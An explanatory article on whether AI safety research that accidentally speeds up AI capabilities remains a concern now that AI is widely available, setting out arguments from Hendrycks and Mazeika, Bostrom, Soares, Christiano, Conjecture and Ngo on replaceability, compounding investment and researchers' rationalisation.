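# Is accidentally advancing AI capabilities still a serious concern now that AI is widely available?

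## What it means to advance AI capabilities by accident

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals that nobody intended. Some people in the field have long worried that their own work speeds up the technology they fear. A method that makes a model (a trained AI system) follow instructions more closely also makes it easier to sell, and a paper on why models fail helps developers fix them. Few of the researchers involved want this result, but many can foresee it, so "by accident" here means only that they did not aim to speed up AI.

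The worry about accidentally advancing AI capabilities arose when few organisations worked on advanced AI and almost nobody else had used it. Now anyone with a phone can use a capable model, and large companies compete to build the next one. Many people conclude that one researcher's carelessness can no longer change much. Others think it still can, and the two sides disagree partly because people use terms loosely.

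### Capabilities, side effects and what would have happened anyway

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, as distinct from whether it does what people want. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that advance both capabilities and alignment, describes capabilities work as improving and expanding what AI systems can do, and alignment work as making them safe, reliable and true to human values. In practice, the two overlap. If an aligned system is one that does what its user intends, then a chess program that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned, because its user intends it to win.

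A capabilities externality occurs when work done for another purpose, such as safety, speeds up progress in AI capabilities as a side effect. Similarly, a haulage firm that fits better brakes for safety may find that its lorries can also take mountain roads faster. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika defined the term in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) by comparing two new models that both score higher than an existing one on a safety measure. One is otherwise no more capable, while the other scores higher partly because it is more capable in general, and that general gain is the externality. They do not call the gain bad in itself, since a smarter system may avoid some failures and cause others, but they object that the safety score alone cannot show whether total risk fell.

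One of their examples is truthfulness, which a model can improve by getting more facts right, matching its confidence to how often it is right, or being honest about what it believes. Getting more facts right is a gain in capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. They also ask researchers to report a standard measure of capability beside every safety result. When they did this for anomaly detection (spotting inputs unlike those a model has seen before), safety scores tended to rise with the model's ordinary accuracy, but some methods raised the safety score without much change in accuracy, so researchers can sometimes avoid the side effect.

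Counterfactual impact is the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. Someone who presses a lift button that has already been pressed has no counterfactual impact on when the lift comes. Research often works like this, because two groups drawing on the same earlier work may reach the same result independently.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology, or of the knowledge behind it, from its first developers to others. It can happen through publication, replication or theft. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) traces the diffusion of nine models similar to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in May 2020. Its companion post, *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, reports that until May 2022 developers mostly obtained such models through their own step-by-step research. Then Meta released OPT-175B, a replica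 of GPT-3, and the usual route became replication by one group followed by open publication.

### Four routes

The most direct way to advance capabilities by accident is to publish a technical idea that others adopt. In *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier argues that such an idea can greatly help the leading developer as well as those who are behind. AI research is broad, and spending more on it does not produce insights at a steady rate, so the leader is unlikely to find everything it needs first. Ideas from others help it build its next system sooner.

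A researcher can also make a product more useful without discovering anything about how to build a smarter one. Suppose a safety team stops a model from inventing legal cases. Law firms that had no use for the model now buy it, and their fees help pay for the chips used to train its successor. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a more direct effect: users prefer smarter models, so training a model on user preferences in the name of human values can make it smarter. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the outputs that people rate higher.

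Publicity can also advance capabilities by attracting investment. Cottier found that publicity about what GPT-3 could do, together with the release of open-source tools, accelerated the development of similar models, even though access to computing power remained a serious barrier. Competitors can therefore learn from a demonstration that a system works and is worth paying for before they see any code. Warnings attract attention too. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, the first essay by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, and it created a stir among AI researchers. Such attention may lead to restraint or to investment, and a writer has little control over which.

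The remaining route is through people. Cottier counts talent among the four main inputs to AI development, alongside computing power, data and algorithmic insights, and thinks it is most closely tied to the insights. A course in AI safety may teach students to train large models and analyze their internals, and some of those students will later take jobs building frontier systems (the most capable in existence at a given time, including unreleased ones). This can happen without anyone leaking or publishing anything. It is also hard to measure, because careers are harder to trace than citations of a paper.

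### Putting protection first

The standard argument for doing safety research despite all these routes is that the order in which technologies arrive matters as well as the speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in 2002 in *Existential Risks*, calling it differential technological development. He started from the premise that people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, since many independent powers could each break a ban. But they can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He concluded that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

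In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later developed the idea for researchers and policymakers outside the small community that had discussed it. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply it to AI by saying that safety researchers should improve safety relative to general capabilities, and that the more cautious among them should avoid advancing general capabilities.

It is not always obvious which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which defends a country but may also make it more willing to strike first. He also thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of bans, since a lock is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar. The most awkward example comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which lists superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies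 especially worth promoting because it could help with other dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way, and wonders whether such classifications just reflect people's current worries. This matters especially for safety researchers, who have an obvious motive to classify their own projects as protective.

### Research that cannot be hurried

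Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a project may not be good on net even if it produces two units of safety progress for each unit of capabilities progress. A researcher who accepts the rule about balance might think that ratio is enough, but he argues that it ignores how long research takes. Some research can run in parallel, so ten times as many people can finish it in roughly a tenth of the time. Other research is serial, meaning each step has to wait for the one before it, so extra people hardly help.

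Soares illustrates the point with a toy model. Suppose that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as able as people across most kinds of work) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that 180 people could work on at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. But if someone's research completes all 900 parallel person-years at once and brings AGI forward by two years, only 24 years remain for the 25-year pieces, and the project fails even though nine-tenths of the safety work is done.

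Soares puts observing how present models behave near the parallel end, since many people can do it at once. He puts the search for the right concepts near the serial end and compares it to the discovery of general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have reached without years of one person's thinking. The numbers are invented, and he says his real picture is more complicated. People dispute how much of alignment is serial. Engineering fields have sped up greatly in wartime by adding people, and if alignment resembles engineering, losing two years does much less harm than the model implies. The counter-argument is that researchers do not yet understand the problem well enough to hand it to engineers.

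But capabilities research also has steps that must be done in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that when two teams do the same work, the second copy adds almost nothing, so more researchers help only to the extent that the work can be divided into different useful tasks. A safety researcher's side effect may therefore barely change the arrival date if it falls on a part of AI development that thousands of others are already working on in parallel, but it could change the date a good deal if it speeds up the slowest step.

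### Why people disagree about speed

People who fear catastrophe value time because it lets safety methods keep up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) compares the capability frontier with a "safety range", the level of capability that existing safety methods can handle. When developers race, researchers have less time to study the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) adds that this time is more useful early, because safety knowledge lowers every hazard that comes after it. Some go much further than asking for care. The AI Futures Project, according to Axios, wants the world to delay superintelligence until 2040.

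Delay has a price, however, and people who do not share the fear (or who share it less) see mostly the price. AI has economic value, and some of them hope for much more than that, including cures for disease. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives this side its most explicit calculation. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose that people now have on average 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, then launching raises life expectancy whenever

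$$(1 - x) \cdot 1400 > 40,$$

that is, whenever $x$ is below about 97 percent. If the gain were only 20 extra years, the same sum would put the limit at one in three.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, waiting is often better, but usually for less than ten years. The longest waits make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. For many settings, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Someone who accepts this should welcome an accidental speed-up early on but object to one that uses up the final pause.

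The result depends heavily on counting only people who are alive now. If future generations count too, the loss from extinction is far greater than the deaths it causes, and a longer wait becomes easier to justify. In the discussion under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not defend the narrower standpoint as correct, or as the one he would endorse all things considered. So two people can agree on the facts about a piece of research, including how many months sooner it brings advanced AI, and still disagree about whether that speedup is harmful.

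### Four phases and one question

Advancing AI capabilities by a few months may also have had different effects at different times, which can be divided into four phases. The first runs to 2019, before large language models worked well. RLHF grew out of work on learning from human preferences that researchers published in this phase, in 2017. The second runs from 2020 to November 2022, when developers scaled up their models with little public notice. GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020, marks this phase. The third began when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, starting a commercial race that lasted through 2025.

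In the fourth phase, from 2026, AI systems do a growing share of AI research. The phase is marked here by the publication in March 2026 of *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which treats that share as something to track. Automation could speed up safety research as well, but the paper warns that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, in which case capabilities would advance faster than safeguards. Faster progress might also push governments to act. The boundaries between phases are a convenience. The second and third in particular overlap in what developers were doing, though they differ in who was paying attention.

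Suppose a researcher publishes an advance that somebody else would have published six months later. Publishing it can bring that advance forward by six months at most, and it usually brings the next generation of AI forward by less, since developers also need chips, data and skilled people. The wide availability of AI could shorten the six months, because more people are now close to finding the same thing, but it could also put the advance to use faster, because more people are ready to pick it up. Wide availability also doesn't mean that the methods are widely known, since millions of people may use a system that only a few hundred know how to build. The remaining question is whether carelessly publishing an advance does less harm now than it would have in 2019, and if so, whether the remaining harm is small enough to ignore.

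## The case that the worry has faded

People who think that careless publication matters less than it did in 2019 usually argue that the side effects of safety research are small compared with everything else that now pushes AI forward, and with the good that the research does. They rarely claim that it has no side effects. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, made this case unusually explicitly in 2023, in the comments under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. The post mainly criticised people who advance capabilities on purpose in the hope of helping alignment, but it also attacked the idea that an advance does little harm if somebody else would soon have made it.

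### Someone else will find it soon

According to the replaceability argument, when many skilled teams work on the same problems, whoever publishes an advance is probably only a little ahead of the others, so publishing it does little harm, however important the advance is. Christiano applied this argument to RLHF, saying that as the technique became more valuable, someone became more certain to develop it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that replaceability only reduces the harm, so it can't justify working on capabilities for their own sake.

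Conjecture replied that markets find good ideas quickly only under heavy competition. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge of AI, and before ChatGPT they felt little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them might have gone unused for years. This is a good objection to the replaceability argument as applied to 2019. But if competition makes ideas more replaceable, the commercial race that followed ChatGPT should have weakened the objection.

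Whether a replacement arrives on time depends on how technologies advance. In the same discussion, a commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, described two simple possibilities. In one, progress follows a trend that depends only on the date, and each new system falls near the trend. A surprisingly good system this year then hardly changes when AGI will arrive. In the other, advances come at random times and add up, so a large one today makes every later level of capability arrive sooner.

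The replaceability argument needs progress to return to something like its earlier trend after a large advance. But when AI Impacts looked at data on AI and other technologies, large advances did not seem to slow later progress, which fits better with advances adding up. The commenter called this work very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. The commenter's best guess was that advances come from a limited stock, so finding one leaves fewer to find. AI Impacts did not test that possibility, because progress in its data was not slowing down. Christiano also expects faster progress now to mean somewhat slower progress later.

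The replaceability argument is also more plausible for some advances than for others. Conjecture argued that instead of large, general-purpose language models, the field might have chosen systems that manipulate symbols, or small models that divide a problem between them. If so, the choice of approach was much harder to replace than any single step taken since. But Conjecture also thought that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had fixed the field's direction by drawing attention to scale. The replaceability argument is strongest for a researcher who publishes a refinement of language models today, because the field has already settled on that approach.

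### A small part of a large field

Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people who work on AI, and they are not trying to make it more capable, so their work probably accounts for little of the progress in capabilities. Christiano said that "incidental capabilities progress from safety research is a small part of total progress", and added that AI research has diminishing returns to having more people work on it at once.

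Suppose that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers ten to one and that the two groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities work, progress would speed up by about 10 percent at most, and probably by much less, since the newcomers would duplicate work and compete for the same chips. Now suppose that safety researchers instead stopped publishing for fear of advancing capabilities, and that this halved safety progress. That loss would be justified only if publishing their work would have sped up capabilities a great deal.

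The reasoning fails if safety research improves AI products more than research aimed directly at improving them. Critics often say that RLHF did this. Defenders answer that it would be strange if this were generally true, because people usually make more progress on a problem when they are trying to solve it.

The imbalance looks even larger in spending. A commenter on *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a page of short posts and replies, put spending on AI safety at $0.1 billion and spending on capabilities at $200 billion, without giving a source for either figure. The commenter inferred that a company that adds similar effort to both will speed up safety more than capabilities. That argument would excuse deliberate advances in capabilities as well as accidental ones. It also assumes that spending on safety improves safety. Another participant saw very little hope of that, arguing that progress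 on alignment had been slow for 22 years and that most people working on it had no viable plan.

Counting the people who work on AI safety is also difficult. In its January 2023 *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours counted researchers, engineers and other staff who worked directly on technical safety, strategy or governance, but not people still in training. It estimated that around 800 people worked in complementary roles, but was highly uncertain about the number. The safety field's share of AI research can therefore vary a good deal depending on who is counted, though hardly any definition would make it large.

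Conjecture warned that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own contribution to capabilities as marginal, the contributions would quickly add up. This is a fair objection to individual excuses, but not to the argument from size, which is already based on the whole field's combined contribution.

### Money that is already coming

Since ChatGPT, customers and investors have needed much less persuading that AI is worth paying for, so another impressive demonstration or alarming warning should do little to increase their spending.

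Conjecture doubts that small additions stay small. It imagined a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment in capabilities, which then grows by 20 percent a year to more than $12 billion after ten years. Shah replied that if capabilities grow exponentially, compounding does not affect when advanced AI arrives. He argued that an advance brings that date forward by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress, and that this interval does not lengthen afterwards.

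Conjecture's own figures can show why. Let $S$ be total investment, growing by 20 percent a year, and let $x$ be a one-off addition that grows at the same rate. Every later level of investment then arrives early by

$$t = \frac{\ln(1 + x/S)}{\ln 1.2} \text{ years.}$$

If the total is $10 billion, an extra $2 billion equals a full year's growth, so the total reaches every later level a year early. If the total is $200 billion, the figure from the discussion on Samin's page, the same $2 billion means it reaches later levels about 20 days early. The extra money compounds in both cases, but the rest of the total compounds too, so the time gained doesn't grow.

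These numbers are only illustrative, and they assume a constant growth rate. A demonstration that brings new companies into the race, or persuades existing ones to expand faster every year, would have a larger effect than the formula predicts. Another commenter in the Conjecture discussion suggested that small early steps might also matter more if growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as the total does. The argument is therefore strongest for publicity that only confirms what investors already believe.

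### Ideas that nobody picks up

A paper can only speed up AI if somebody uses it. Researchers tend to believe strongly in their own approach, and it is hard to talk them into another one, even for people who try. People who think the worry has faded conclude that an idea will probably go unused if its author isn't promoting it. Developers also often know what is holding their systems back but not how to fix it, so a safety paper that merely names the weakness gives them little.

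A disputed example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game run on a language model, knew about the technique for a few years before it spread. Developers then trained their models to use it. Conjecture regards this as a case where silence slowed progress.

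Christiano disagrees. He doubts that the idea came from AI Dungeon and thinks it caught on when models became capable enough to benefit from it. He says developers had discussed it many times among themselves, and that any delay had almost no effect on when advanced AI will arrive. If he is right, an idea that comes too early does little harm. But even on his account, developers adopted this one quickly once their models were ready. Conjecture adds that the idea then made models more useful to customers and helped attract investment.

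The difficulty of getting ideas adopted is also in tension with the replaceability argument. If developers often overlook good ideas, we can less safely assume that one of them would soon have had the same idea. The two arguments can still both hold if developers find the obvious ideas themselves and ignore the rest. But neither covers ideas that few people would think of and anyone can recognise as useful once they see them. An example is a small change to training that comes with code and a higher score, which a developer could try without sharing the author's outlook.

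### Christiano's estimate

Christiano told Conjecture that its argument needed numbers, and he supplied some. He compared the harm from the side effects of safety research with the good that the same research does, using three inputs:

- $A$ is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) as a fraction of all AI researchers. He took it to be 1 or 10 percent, depending on how broadly one counts.
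- $B$ is how much those researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, as a fraction of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10 percent.
- $C$ is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

Over one month, safety researchers produce a month of safety progress. If they had all worked on capabilities instead, they would have added roughly $A$ months of capabilities progress. As a side effect of their safety work, they add $B$ times that amount, and each month of it does $C$ times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. With the lower value of $A$, this gives

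$$\frac{\text{harm}}{\text{good}} = A \times B \times C = 0.01 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 0.01.$$

The higher value gives 0.1, so the side effects cancel between 1 and 10 percent of the safety work's value.

$C$ is greater than one because safety research is not the only useful thing people do before advanced AI arrives. If it is one of about ten equally important kinds of preparation, losing a month of all of them does about ten times as much harm as a month of safety research does good. But Christiano noticed that in this calculation safety research was only a tenth of the preparation, while capabilities research was the only thing bringing advanced AI closer. Better chips, experience with products and newly trained workers also bring it closer, and he put capabilities research's contribution at under 30 percent of the total. Multiplying by 0.3 lowers the range to 0.3 to 3 percent, and his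 own estimate was about 1 percent.

Only the first row of the table below uses Christiano's inputs. The other rows are illustrative, each with a different value for either $B$ or $C$. No row includes the 30 percent correction.

| Inputs | $B$ | $C$ | Harm as a share of the good, if $A$ = 1% | Harm as a share of the good, if $A$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's guesses | 0.1 | 10 | 1% | 10% |
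| Illustrative: safety work speeds up capabilities ten times as much as capabilities work does | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1,000% |
| Illustrative: a month of time is worth a hundred months of safety research | 0.1 | 100 | 10% | 100% |

At 100 percent, the side effects cancel all the good. Christiano considered $B$ the most interesting source of disagreement. He had the impression that other people in AI safety put it closer to 1, or even closer to 10 for good alignment work. He said side effects would be worth thinking about if $B$ were 1, and a major consideration in choosing projects if it were 10.

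People's guesses about $B$ thus differ by a factor of a hundred, so the result depends mostly on $B$. It depends almost as much on $C$. Christiano asked whether there are two, ten or a hundred other kinds of preparation as important as safety research, and his guess of ten rests on little more than judgement. Soares's argument that some safety research cannot be hurried would also raise $C$, because time would then be worth much more than extra effort. Christiano rejects that argument, saying Soares offered no real evidence for it.

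Christiano thought that avoiding side effects would hurt safety research far more than people assume. He guessed that giving up 30 percent of possible topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting output by 30 percent across the board. The first results on a topic are often the most valuable, and researchers who abandon a topic crowd into the remaining ones and get in each other's way.

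Doubling a 30 percent loss gives 60 percent. (Quadrupling it gives 120 percent, which is impossible, so the upper end is best read as emphasis.) With $C$ at 10, giving up those topics would be worthwhile only if $B$ were above 0.6 with $A$ at 10 percent, or above 6 with $A$ at 1 percent, even if it removed every side effect. Someone who accepts Christiano's guess of 0.1 should easily reject the trade.

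### What an average can hide

The estimate describes safety research as a whole, and a few projects could be very different from the rest. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable safety projects. Ninety-nine do nothing for capabilities, and one speeds up capabilities ten times as much as direct work on capabilities would. The average $B$ is then 0.1, which matches Christiano's guess. But for the exceptional project $B$ is 10, and the harm from its side effects is one to ten times the good from its safety results. Christiano's estimate for the whole field would be correct but would still mislead the people working on that project.

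A rare case like this also makes the average hard to estimate. Someone who examined ten of the projects at random would miss the exceptional one nine times out of ten and conclude that safety research has no side effects. If that project were a hundred times as effective as direct work, instead of ten times, the average would rise from 0.1 to 1, but the typical project would look the same. General facts about the number of safety researchers or their aims cannot rule out such a case. Christiano accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn his general expectation, though he thought safety people who worried about side effects mostly did not engage with those details realistically.

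Uneven effects also weaken his point about how much researchers would have to give up. If one project in a hundred does nearly all the damage, nobody has to avoid 30 percent of all topics. Researchers would have to recognise the dangerous project, which may be hard in advance, and then delay it or keep it private. The field would lose little unless that project also produced much of its safety progress. That could well happen, because a method that works on real systems is more useful for both safety and capabilities. The estimate is therefore a good reason not to make every safety researcher worry about side effects, but it doesn't show that a particular paper is harmless.

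### How much depends on AI being everywhere

None of Christiano's three inputs measures how many people use AI. He made the estimate within months of ChatGPT's release, and the spread of AI since then could change the result only indirectly. For example, $A$ falls if companies hire capabilities researchers faster than the safety field grows. Competition between developers doesn't clearly lower $B$, because it also makes deliberate capabilities work easier to replace. But competition should reduce how much any one researcher can speed up progress, which the formula treats as proportional to headcount.

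Meanwhile, $C$ is likely to rise. Christiano expected this to happen as the wider world responded and adapted to AI, and he thought $C$ had been much less than 10 in the past because little useful preparation was happening. Losing a month does more harm when more people would have used it well. On his model, then, side effects become more important over time unless something else shrinks at least as fast as $C$ grows.

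Wide availability supports the view that the worry has faded mainly because it attracts competitors and money. With several more well-funded teams at work, one of them might rediscover an unpublished training method sooner.

People also defend work close to the frontier for reasons that have little to do with the spread of AI. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for the AI developer Anthropic in 2025, one reason he gave was the chance to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He was not confident that Anthropic was the best place for him, but he thought it plausible enough to be worth finding out. That reason depends on how much good he can do there, and it could hold even if his work sped up AI a little. The commenter on Samin's page relied on the small size of the safety field, which would matter just as much if the public had no access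 to AI.

Christiano wrote in 2023 that faster AI progress was by then probably harmful on balance, and that people who worry about extinction should generally want AI deployment to be slower and smoother. Other things being equal, he favoured safety topics that speed up capabilities as little as possible, but he did not consider this a major factor in choosing a project. He thought the effect on capabilities mattered far more when people advanced AI deliberately to make it safer, either by giving cautious developers more influence or by making the change more gradual. Conjecture was also most concerned about deliberate acceleration, but it worried enough about accidental acceleration to have a policy on sharing hazardous information.

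## The case that careless work still matters

Some people, including Conjecture in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, accept that safety research causes only a small part of AI progress but distrust the reasoning researchers use to call a particular side effect negligible. Conjecture thought competition was missing when good ideas went unused, and ChatGPT has since brought that competition. But Conjecture also said that markets need informed people to make an effort, and such people may still be scarce, because most companies that have entered the market since then build products on other companies' models. If only a few dozen people know enough to notice an improvement in frontier model training, adding companies that rent finished models will not get it noticed any sooner.

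An idea published early also stays available. Conjecture pointed out that a technique may be safe with GPT-3 and unsafe with GPT-4, and that developers build known techniques into later models much earlier. A researcher who tests a method on today's systems and finds it harmless has therefore learned little about its effect on the next ones, and there is no good theory for predicting that effect. But someone else might have found the same technique by the time the stronger model arrived, so the argument still depends on how likely that was.

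### When everyone expects someone else to do it

Conjecture's warning that marginal contributions add up may understate the problem, because the joint effect of several groups can be larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose four groups could each build the first popular chatbot. The first would finish in January, the second in April, the third in July, and the fourth two years after the first. If only the first group holds back, the chatbot arrives three months later. If only the second or only the third holds back, nothing changes. But if all three hold back, it arrives two years later, even though their separate effects, each correctly calculated, total three months.

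Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, makes a similar point about real chatbots in *What just happened?* (2026). He expects the team behind ChatGPT justified the launch by thinking someone else would do it. But he says the people most likely to have done it instead were also researchers who at least nominally cared about alignment and who justified their own work in the same way. He calls this a "colossal coordination failure".

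How much time the groups could gain by holding back depends on how soon a group that doesn't join them would finish. If the fourth group in the example would finish in October of the first year, the other three would gain nine months, not two years, by holding back. The spread of AI has produced more groups like the fourth, many of them with little interest in safety. So the argument is weaker for products that many companies could build, but it still has force where only a few teams can take the next step and safety researchers have influence in all of them.

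### Who judges that a side effect is small

A research group can publish a result without anyone else's agreement, which makes harmful publication more likely than the typical group's judgement would suggest. Suppose that ten groups have the same result, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each group has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmless. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one group publishes is

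$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

Partly because of this ability to act alone, Conjecture wanted the case for advancing capabilities to be overwhelming, whereas most decisions need only a convincing one. Its other reason was that capabilities work brings money and prestige, so people find arguments for it faster than arguments for caution. Conjecture meant this standard mainly for deliberate acceleration. If it applied to every side effect, it would rule out most experiments on real models, because researchers can rarely show in advance that developers will learn nothing from an experiment.

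Rohin Shah, who had worked at DeepMind and at CHAI, an academic AI safety centre, disputed the claim about incentives in the discussion under Conjecture's post. The pressures he listed mostly pushed the other way. Alignment researchers feel uncomfortable about contributing to a problem that could end humanity, and their friends and colleagues expect them to work on safety. Some also prefer mathematical or philosophical puzzles to engineering. Shah could find little writing that urged safety researchers to see benefits in advancing capabilities, only a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one other short post, whereas far more had been written in favour of slowing down.

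Conjecture answered that alignment researchers live among AI developers and care about status as much as anyone else. Shah said he would not have objected to the narrower claim that researchers should worry about bias in places where capabilities work has high status. Another participant, who had joined OpenAI, said capabilities work did attract researchers because it was easier to fund and more prestigious, and because it was tempting to believe that the danger was small.

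These personal reports suggest that the pressure varies between workplaces. It has probably grown since 2023. Ngo says that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and a commenter on his post estimated that a capabilities job would very likely pay ten times their current income. Commercial success weakens the worry by bringing in competitors who make each researcher easier to replace, but it also strengthens the worry by giving researchers more reason to exaggerate how replaceable they are.

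### Ngo's argument from rationalisation

Ngo starts from the fact that nobody can observe what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Both the past and the future could go many ways, so a researcher who wants to do a project can usually find a scenario in which it helps. According to Ngo, the wish for money or standing, or a strong desire to have an impact, then leads people to concentrate on the scenarios that suit them. They can do this without lying, and clever people can do it best.

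Colleagues could correct the bias if they were willing to point it out. Ngo thinks the alignment community mostly failed to do this because its members were afraid to criticise powerful people and gave everyone the benefit of the doubt. As a result, they could not agree on who was sincere. He includes himself, and recalls voting down a post that questioned the community's silence about AI companies because he feared alienating OpenAI.

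One of Ngo's examples concerns overhangs. An overhang is capability that existing hardware, money or models would allow but nobody has yet developed, so it could arrive suddenly. Some safety researchers argued that speeding up progress early would use up overhangs and make later progress slower. Ngo objects that people chose whichever input to AI they wanted to speed up and assumed that some other input would limit progress later. If one person defends faster algorithms this way, another defends more investment and a third defends a larger supply of chips, no input is left to limit progress.

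A commenter replied that the overhang argument is about how fast AI progresses at a given level of capability. If developers reach that level earlier, they have less computing power when they get there, so the next steps take longer even though everything happens sooner. This version is coherent, and Ngo's objection does not refute it. But when Ngo asked for a write-up of the best version, the commenter didn't know of a great one and could only recommend Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and some of Christiano's posts. Researchers relied on the argument for years without a full public statement of it.

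Ngo also describes how the meaning of safety research can broaden through a series of reasonable steps. One researcher works directly on the hard parts of alignment. A second does experiments that should make that work easier, and a third builds stronger models for the experiments. In the comments on his post, Ngo says that the community came to count all three as doing alignment work, although the third may be doing the same work as a capabilities researcher.

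He thinks the community is still making this mistake. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes him listing four current strategies that he expects to repeat earlier errors. One is alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, especially building AI systems to do alignment research.

### Choosing on behalf of many people

Ngo compares researchers' estimates of their own marginal impact to an investor's plan to profit from a bubble by selling just before it bursts. The investor has to predict what other people will do while those people are trying to make the same prediction. Ngo proposes that researchers instead assume they are choosing for a much wider group than themselves.

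Some of his reasons for this involve ordinary cause and effect. A researcher's choice helps set the norms of the field, and other people may copy it or take it as permission. He also thinks it is safer to overestimate one's influence than to underestimate it, because people who underestimate theirs are careless when their actions matter most. Finally, he suggests that people who were right early about the danger of AI are likely to be right about other things, which would make their work more influential than average.

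His remaining reasons are more philosophical. One is that people who think alike will tend to reach the same decision even if they never communicate, so someone deciding whether to publish is in a sense deciding for all of them. Another is the moral intuition, associated with Immanuel Kant, that people should act only in ways they could want everyone to act. A commenter doubted that people's decisions are so closely linked at present, and thought that calculating the effects of one's own action was a good enough approximation. That objection does not affect the reasons about norms and copying.

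A harder problem is that the principle does not determine which choice to make. Ngo thinks people who followed it would be less likely to join an unethical organisation in the hope of reducing its harm. But one of his critics imagined that everyone worried about extinction had left frontier work 15 years ago. In that scenario, Google, Facebook, Nvidia and many academics would have carried on more slowly, and today's companies might have no leaders who had ever acknowledged the risk. Another participant pointed out that this critic had applied Ngo's own principle and reached the opposite conclusion.

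Publication raises the same difficulty. If every safety researcher published every useful training method, the combined effect on capabilities could be large. But if they all kept their methods private, safety research would slow down, and Christiano expected the harm from that to be severe. Researchers who consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do have less reason to dismiss one paper as too small to matter, but they still have to estimate which policy is worse.

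### Whether to rely on fallible estimates

In the comments, Ngo proposed a norm of distrusting such estimates. His community would treat an appeal to a very hard-to-evaluate scenario as a rationalisation unless the person making it had shown a great deal of integrity. For example, he would want to be confident that they would expose bad behaviour by their employer or oppose their boss's research plan if they thought it harmful.

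The commenter debating Ngo agreed that these judgements are difficult and that rationalisation is probably common, but saw no great alternative to making them. The commenter preferred people to do their honest best, even with some self-deception, because a norm strict enough to keep out rationalised work would demand too much conformity and exclude too many good strategies. Ngo compared this to the response he gets from capabilities researchers, who concede each of his points about the danger and then go back to work. He said that people in that position should find an alternative or "go sit on a beach somewhere". The commenter thought that the alignment community's work did more good than harm by a good margin, so things would get worse if everyone in it stopped.

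Another participant argued that the risk of rationalisation is a reason to favour standard methods, such as ordinary economics, because others can check the work. This is awkward for Ngo, since his principle leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Someone applying it has to decide how large the group is and which description of the choice its members share. "Publish this result" and "publish results like this one" may lead to different answers. Other motives can also distort judgement. A commenter told Ngo that his contrarian posts had brought him plenty of approval, and a researcher who enjoys feeling important may overestimate the danger of their own paper.

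A less drastic proposal of Ngo's avoids much of this dispute. He wants people making complicated decisions to state publicly which beliefs their choice depends on, and to admit it later if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. A researcher who expects three other teams to find the same method within six months could write that down before deciding whether to publish. If the researcher keeps the method private, the prediction is easy to check. Publishing makes it impossible to check, because nobody can then see how long the other teams would have taken. This problem weakens the evidence about replaceability in general, because the cases people most want to learn about are usually the ones in which someone published.

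### Bad reasoning and actual harm

Ngo says he can't reliably do the large-scale reasoning about consequences needed to judge whether speeding up AI has been bad for the world. But he is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, a tendency he calls "pessimization", should not be trusted with great power, and neither should communities that fail to hold them accountable.

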